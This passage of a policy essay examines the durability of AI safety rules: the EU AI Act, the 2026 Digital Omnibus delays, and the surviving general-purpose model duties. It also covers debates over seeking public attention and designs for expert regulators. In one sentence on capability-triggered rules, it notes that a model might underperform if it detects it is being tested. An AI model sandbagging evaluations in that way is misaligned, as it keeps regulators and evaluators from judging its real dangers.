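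Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, propose a similar sequence for new technologies: laissez-faire, awareness, politicisation, regulation and then a "cool-off" phase, in which authorities apply and enforce the rules. They argue that very few politicised issues return to laissez-faire. This may be right, but a rule can remain in place and still lose much of its content.

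### What makes a reform last

In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik and his co-author Zelizer describe how a later government can undo a reform by repealing it, underfunding it, or passing new policies that make it irrelevant. Opponents also get more chances as time passes. Patashnik warns in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that they can regroup when decisions move to other institutions or to later officeholders.

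A reform is more likely to last if it creates groups that benefit from keeping it, which political scientists call positive policy feedback. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is the standard example. Doctors had opposed it, but President Lyndon Johnson was confident that pensioners would defend their new benefits, and they did. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had no such defenders, because it removed special tax breaks to simplify the system, which helped nearly everyone a little. George H. W. Bush was vice president when it passed, yet as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

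Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms also break up the old relationships between an industry and its regulators. American airline deregulation did this when Congress abolished the board that had set fares and new airlines built their businesses on the freedom to compete. The example is only partly encouraging for AI safety, because safety rules still need a regulator.

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts usually ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will build support afterwards. Many AI safety rules would build little support, because the people they protect never find out that the rules protected them. The more likely defenders are businesses, such as auditors who sell the required tests and developers who have already paid to comply and don't want cheaper rivals to avoid the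 same expense.

American laws are more likely to keep their original form if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when they passed, according to research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan that Patashnik and Zelizer cite. A federal AI law passed in 2027, under divided government, would lack that advantage.

### The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few voters had used a chatbot. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment software and medical devices, and set transparency requirements for some others. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

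After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament and the Council added a chapter to the EU's AI Act on the kind of model behind it. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy jointly called for companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop binding duties, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal that December, during a year of intense public argument about AI.

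Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But it left most of the practical detail to a code of practice.

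Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, which involved nearly a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary. A company that rejects it must still obey the law but can show compliance in another way.

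Duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that national authorities began enforcement on the same day. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were also due to start then, but the EU had postponed them less than a week earlier.

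### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The postponement came from a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Negotiators had hoped to agree in April 2026 but disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May, and the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July.

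| Subject | AI Act as passed in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Mostly under machinery law, which must add matching requirements by August 2028 |
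| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must ensure a sufficient level | Employers must take measures to support it |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Safety duties and fines for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |

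The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes a product more convenient no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger someone. Some companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk now have less to register in a public database.

For some systems, the delay amounts to an exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the duties. Under the original date, it would have had to meet them from the first sale. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

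In early December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the main high-risk duties do not. According to the website *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it is misleading to say simply that the EU delayed the AI Act. The AI Office also gained powers, and now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect the premises of companies that make such systems, fine them, and charge up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. The law requires the Office to have "adequate resources" but sets no amount, so its capacity depends on the annual budget.

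The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), says the measures help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If critics like Raposo are right that the EU has only postponed the problem, companies will probably ask for another delay as December 2027 approaches.

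### Why the EU delayed the rules

The official reason is that the technical standards were late, and the evidence supports this. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume it meets the law. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a duty such as "accuracy" requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many governments were also late in setting up the national authorities to enforce the rules.

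The delay in technical standards explains the new dates well, but not why the EU reduced the duty to train staff, which needs no standard, or moved machinery to another law. In the recitals, the part of the law that gives its reasons, the EU justifies these changes by citing the burden on small companies and overlapping rules.

Concern about competitiveness explains more of the pattern. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had argued in a 2024 report on Europe's economy that regulation was holding back its technology companies. In September 2025 he called for a halt to the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed one two months later. It wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready,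 or by a final deadline at the latest, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The sequence suggests that lobbying mattered, although the missed deadlines alone could have led to the same events.

The American government also pressed the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules disadvantaged American companies. The recitals don't mention this, but legislators were unlikely to write it down, so the changes they made are better evidence. Most of the leading general-purpose models are American, and the EU did not change the safety duties and fines for those models. The exemption for machinery mainly helps manufacturers, many of them European. American companies also benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules, so trade pressure may have contributed, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

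It is harder to show that falling public attention caused the delay. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, AI's share of speeches rose between 2023 and 2026. Public support for regulation also seems to have remained strong, at least in Britain. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reports that 72 per cent of people surveyed in 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for regulation, said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, 10 points more than in the previous survey. In late 2025, 89 per cent of 1,928 British adults agreed that companies should not release AI products until they had proved them safe, even if this slowed things down.

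People can pay more attention to AI while hardly noticing the dates when the AI Act's rules start to apply, which are set in Article 113. The Omnibus offers some evidence of this. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused an outcry by making sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission's proposal had contained no ban on systems that make such images. Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the deal in May included one, alongside weaker and later duties for industry. Legislators thus added a rule that voters could easily understand while postponing others that few could describe. A monthly count of newspaper articles on each set of rules would properly test whether public attention explains the difference.

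The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Missing standards gave the EU a good reason to delay, and concern about competitiveness made governments willing to cut further. The public had little interest in the particular duties, so governments risked little by doing so. The causes are also connected, because companies supply many of the experts who write European standards. There is no evidence that those experts deliberately worked slowly, but the delay did not hurt their employers.

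### Softer rules after 2024 and the push of 2026

Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, compared policy documents from the United States, the EU and China. They found that the United States described the problem as a gap in innovation, the EU as a lack of trust and China as a threat to stability. After 2024, however, all three moved towards what the paper calls "regulatory softening", which puts innovation ahead of precaution. Mark and Morison link the change to record investment, faster technical progress and wider use of AI.

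Their documents end in early 2025 and mostly concern how public bodies use algorithms to make decisions, so the finding may not extend to frontier safety. Some later events support it. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies with the most powerful models, but had not proposed a bill by December 2025. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the EU's governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for a separate data law that would let companies use more personal data to train AI.

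However, in 2026 the EU also banned two more practices and began to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The US Congress and the White House moved towards closer oversight of frontier models, though without a new federal law. The softening of rules therefore describes 2025 better than 2026, although it continued in European data law. Downs's single cycle of attention fits these events poorly, because a new accident or capability can revive attention before it has fully faded.

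### Why the frontier rules survived

The rules for general-purpose models had several advantages over the high-risk rules. They had already started to apply when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so postponing them would have meant suspending existing duties. They cover a small number of rich developers, several of which had published their own safety policies. The high-risk rules cover thousands of hospitals, banks and manufacturers in every member state. The code of practice also gave developers of general-purpose models something to follow while formal standards were missing. Independent experts finished it within a year, but the high-risk standards were mostly unfinished more than three years after the Commission requested them.

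These rules may also have gained some defenders. A developer that has paid for tests under the code has a reason to want Meta to do something equivalent. Smaller companies that build products on a large model benefit from the documentation its developer must give them. Neither group has yet had to defend the rules against a serious attempt to weaken them, so we can only guess whether either would.

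Addressing severe risks doesn't by itself make a frontier rule durable. President Biden imposed the reporting duty for the largest models by executive order, which Trump revoked in a day. Britain's promised law never became a bill. The European duties were part of a statute, and the Commission, Parliament and 27 governments took about eight months to change even its less popular parts.

The duties could still weaken without any change to the statute. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and make it valid throughout the EU, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds the code inadequate, but a company that follows the code does not get the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards provide. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose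 models. When it does, committees will have to define an adequate test for dangerous capabilities, and developers will have far more experts to send than anyone else.

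## Whether to seek or avoid public attention, and how to protect expert judgement

People who want strong AI safety rules generally agree that developers' experts shouldn't dominate the committees that write the detailed rules. They disagree about whether more public attention and anger would help. Some are trying to make voters care much more about AI, while others expect that attention to make the rules worse.

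### Settling the details quietly

In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that policy becomes volatile and imprecise once an aspect of AI draws wide public attention. Voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever the real cause. Politicians will attach AI to arguments they already make, as Bernie Sanders has done with corporate power. Support for a safety law will then rise and fall with the economy and other news, neither of which has much to do with whether the law would work.

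Leicht therefore sorts policies by how much precision they need. Frontier safety rules and international treaties need a lot, because a clumsy version can do more harm than good. For example, a heavy-handed release rule might lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders see even less of them. On such issues, he wants industry and safety advocates to compromise away from public view. He also suggests that they coordinate their political spending to discourage politicians from campaigning on these issues.

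Leicht makes an exception for measures that cannot pass without public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs. Advocates should have proposals ready for these measures and for any issue that will attract public attention anyway. Someone who expects a populist campaign about AI and jobs could start persuading its likely leaders now that a higher corporate income tax would be better policy than a narrow tax on AI use and just as popular. Leicht also accepts that public pressure is good at blocking policies. For example, the people who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws did not have to agree on what should replace it.

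Leicht writes that his concern about delaying the public's say "keeps me up". He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution during their term, after which voters judge the record. That is a fair description of representative government, but it fits poorly with his advice on spending. The spending would keep these issues quiet during election campaigns, which is when voters judge records.

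Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes a practical case against a mass movement. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but useful safety policies change with the technology. Leicht argues that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already be unworkable. Supporters who joined because they dislike large technology companies could also take the movement over. And politicians treat public support as a sign of a wider mood, so they may discount it if they learn that wealthy donors organised it. He prefers groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode.

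### Bringing the public in

Those who favour mobilisation reply that quiet negotiation has been tried and has achieved too little. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, its successor lost the audit requirement, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules while few voters were paying attention. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. On this view, safety advocates who stay out of politics would leave others to shape it.

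The campaigners disagree about what to tell the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend focusing on everyday harms. They draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, but 60 per cent worried about its effect on human relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. People seemed to care about AI mostly as part of problems they already had.

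Unlike the five-country survey, a test in October 2025 compared campaign messages. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages and poor at measuring their effect. In its simplest form, a message's score is

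score = (times chosen as most motivating − times chosen as least motivating) / times shown

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average zero if all the messages appear equally often. There would be a first and a last theme whether all 18 messages or none of them would get people to protest. The respondents also only said what would move them, and in the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people promised to sign than did.

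Each theme has three messages, so a single badly written one can change the theme's rank. One line about an AI therapist noticeably lowered the mental health score. According to the abstract, existential risk is the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The focus groups also suggest a problem for a campaign built around jobs, because people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

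Three of the four people who wrote the paper work for either the campaign agency Blue State or the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge the main weakness in their plan. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks, but it could equally lead only to age limits and warning labels. They say the wider benefit depends on campaigners deliberately connecting chatbot harms to catastrophic risks.

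ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes the strongest case for talking about extinction directly. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that a ban would require governments to give up so much growth and military advantage that only a clear understanding of the danger could sustain it, and that vague dislike of AI would produce half-measures. They think most politicians have never heard the argument in plain terms, and that nearly everyone who does will accept it, because nobody gains from human extinction. They report that more than 110 British lawmakers, about half of those they briefed, went on to support their campaign.

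A critic commenting on Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the statement's 112 supporters, about as many as the 33 who had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. Alfour replied that he meant to disprove experts who had said politicians would never discuss extinction. The signatures do disprove that, but the statement asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" rather than a ban, so it doesn't show that the politicians who signed it would accept the drawbacks of a ban.

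Some evidence suggests that the extinction argument can persuade people who hear it in full. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a Harvard event, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The audience was not typical of voters, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and arrived thinking extinction as likely as not. Still, the result is compatible with the message test, because an argument can convince people and yet be a poor way to get their attention.

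ControlAI and Leicht favour opposite strategies, but both think a coalition of everyone with a grievance against AI would produce bad policy. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI cite environmentalists who opposed nuclear power even though it could have reduced emissions. They put their chance of achieving a ban at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year and 30 per cent with $500 million, figures they describe as mostly gut feeling. Success depends partly on public debate not becoming distracted or confused, but Leicht expects that it will.

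### Three questions of fact

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much say voters should have in technical policy, but much of it is about what companies, voters and legislatures will do.

Leicht's strategy needs companies to compromise without a public fight. He warns them that refusing will force safety advocates to seek populist allies, who will write worse rules later. The record suggests that companies accept modest duties fairly easily and resist expensive ones. Most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice, although Meta refused. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) observed that vocal critics of California's SB 1047 largely kept up their opposition even after substantive concessions. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that the industry network Leading the Future raised $125 million to oppose candidates who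 favoured regulation. Leicht himself argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, in early 2025, that quiet deals in Congress work only for policies that require little money or political capital.

His warning to industry also depends on the populist pressure he wants to limit, because companies will fear a backlash only if somebody might start one. A quiet negotiator therefore benefits from public campaigners, as long as he can still offer a deal that ends the conflict.

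Both strategies depend on being able to steer public attention. Mobilisers want to direct it to harms whose remedies also reduce catastrophic risk, while Leicht wants to keep it away from certain issues for a while. Avoiding attention is no longer realistic for AI as a whole, since candidates across the United States campaigned on AI in the 2026 midterms. It is still quite realistic for particular clauses, such as those setting when the AI Act's duties begin.

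Attention to one danger doesn't necessarily reduce concern about another. In a study the University of Zurich reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people exposed to warnings about extinction remained concerned about AI's immediate harms. This weakens the objection that ControlAI's message distracts the public. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding and regulatory attention. A committee with little time has to choose between issues, even if voters worry about both. Campaigners seem to find it easier to add an issue to public debate than to control which bill results.

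The choice also depends on how much time there is. Leicht would give elected officials at least until the run-up to the next presidential election to produce a body of work. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he expected deadlock until the midterms and then an opening, because politicians would no longer want to save the issue for the campaign. That opening has arrived, and the 2028 campaign will narrow it again. Anyone who expects uncontrollable AI within two years has much less reason to wait for a careful compromise and more reason to gamble on a movement.

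*The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It estimates that the number doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, a majority of the 535 members would have discussed these topics publicly in about 15 months. But members risk almost nothing by mentioning a danger in a speech, and growth of this kind usually slows once the most interested people have spoken.

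Past cases support starting the technical work early, whether experts seek public attention or avoid it. Britain took six years to turn the Warnock report into an Act, and European standards bodies took more than three to publish their first AI standard, but a scandal can bring a bill to a vote within days. In Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper says that public outrage disciplines politicians but does not supply policy details. Those come from people who have worked on a solution for years and are ready when the opportunity arrives.

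### Designs that keep experts useful during a fight

Legislatures can also write rules so that a public fight does less damage to the experts' work. The most basic method is for elected politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable and for experts to judge whether a given system exceeds it, roughly as Parliament and the embryology regulator do in Britain. The Netherlands does this for floods. Its flood standards, in force since 2017, aim to ensure that by 2050 nobody behind the main dikes faces more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The law turns this aim into a standard for each stretch of dike, so engineers can assess the dikes without having to decide how much risk to life is acceptable.

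The drawback of setting a limit in law is that it can outlast the knowledge behind it. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, so the ban came to cover risks close to zero. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. AI tests are changing much faster than food chemistry did. There is also no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the yearly probability of one.

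A requirement can also apply only when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy works this way. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This kind of requirement addresses Leicht's complaint that rules for future dangers impose burdens immediately and bring benefits only later. It also goes out of date more slowly than a threshold based on computing power.

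But the outcome then depends on the test. Developers would dispute its method, as economists disputed how the EU estimates the output gap, and a model might perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. Under Anthropic's policy, the company also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. A law could give that decision to a public body, which would need testers skilled enough to defend its decisions.

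Independent evaluators can provide some of that skill and have less reason than developers to overlook bad results. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gave the public an account that did not come only from OpenAI. But evaluators need access, and often money, from the companies they examine. Financial auditing shows how this dependence can go wrong. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. The firm approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. A regulator could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, but it would have to collect the levy, and evaluators might worry about pleasing the regulator instead.

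Shared appointments are meant to stop one party from taking over an expert body. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which no party may hold more than three. Most important decisions need four votes, so neither party can use the commission alone against its opponents. This often causes deadlock, so a law that set up an AI regulator in this way would have to specify whether a tied vote allows or blocks a model's release. Reserving seats by party may also suggest to voters that test results depend on party. Party limits do not guarantee protection either. The Federal Trade Commission also limits how many members may come from one party, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members.

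Publishing reasons protects experts by letting outsiders check their work. After the glyphosate dispute, the EU passed a law in 2019 that requires its food safety agency to publish the studies companies submit. Companies must also notify the agency when they commission a study, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. An AI regulator could publish its methods, its scores and the arguments that came closest to changing its decisions. It would have to withhold some details, because a full account of how a model helped someone with a pathogen might help others too. Outside specialists with security clearance could check the withheld parts, but the public would have to trust them.

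Citizens' panels give elected politicians a better idea of what people would accept after hearing the evidence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 members of the public and a judge to consider the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over several weekends, and in 2017 recommended a substantial change. The following year, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the restrictions. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes linking this kind of public deliberation to international AI meetings.

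A citizens' panel is better suited to deciding how much risk is tolerable than to judging a laboratory test. It also takes months, and politicians can make matters worse by ignoring its recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of a convention of 150 French citizens "without filter". When he then rejected or weakened many of them, participants felt cheated, with some reason.

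### Hidden values and protected incumbents

All these designs move some decisions away from everyday politics, including value choices such as the pass mark for a biological weapons test. Even the list of dangers to test for reflects a judgement about whose harms count. Presenting these choices as measurement keeps voters from contesting them.

Insulated rules can also protect the companies that already lead the market. Suppose a full set of tests costs $2 million per model. That is 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. The large developer can afford to support such a rule and will probably have helped design the tests. Exempting small companies removes the unfairness but could leave a dangerous model untested. Paying for their tests with public money would be better, though taxpayers would then be helping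 to bring a private product to market.

The best reply to the charge of hidden values is that a body can be both independent and open. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet it. The committee publishes its members' votes and reasons. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. Critics therefore know which minister to blame if the target seems wrong, and can challenge the forecast without demanding that politicians set interest rates.

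Openness also eases Leicht's democratic problem, because low salience does not require secrecy. A legislature can publish a draft rule, the evidence and a list of everyone who lobbied on it, even if only a few hundred people will read them. The leak of Anthropic's draft bill showed that a small expert audience can force at least a promise of changes. Those readers don't represent the public, but they can warn others if a technical clause contains a political decision. Culpepper told Democracy Paradox that an independent agency should justify its work by the good it does for citizens and not only by abstractions such as the market.

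That will be harder for an AI regulator than for a central bank. Anyone can check a central bank's explanation against last month's inflation figure, but a regulator that prevents an AI disaster has no comparable figure to publish.
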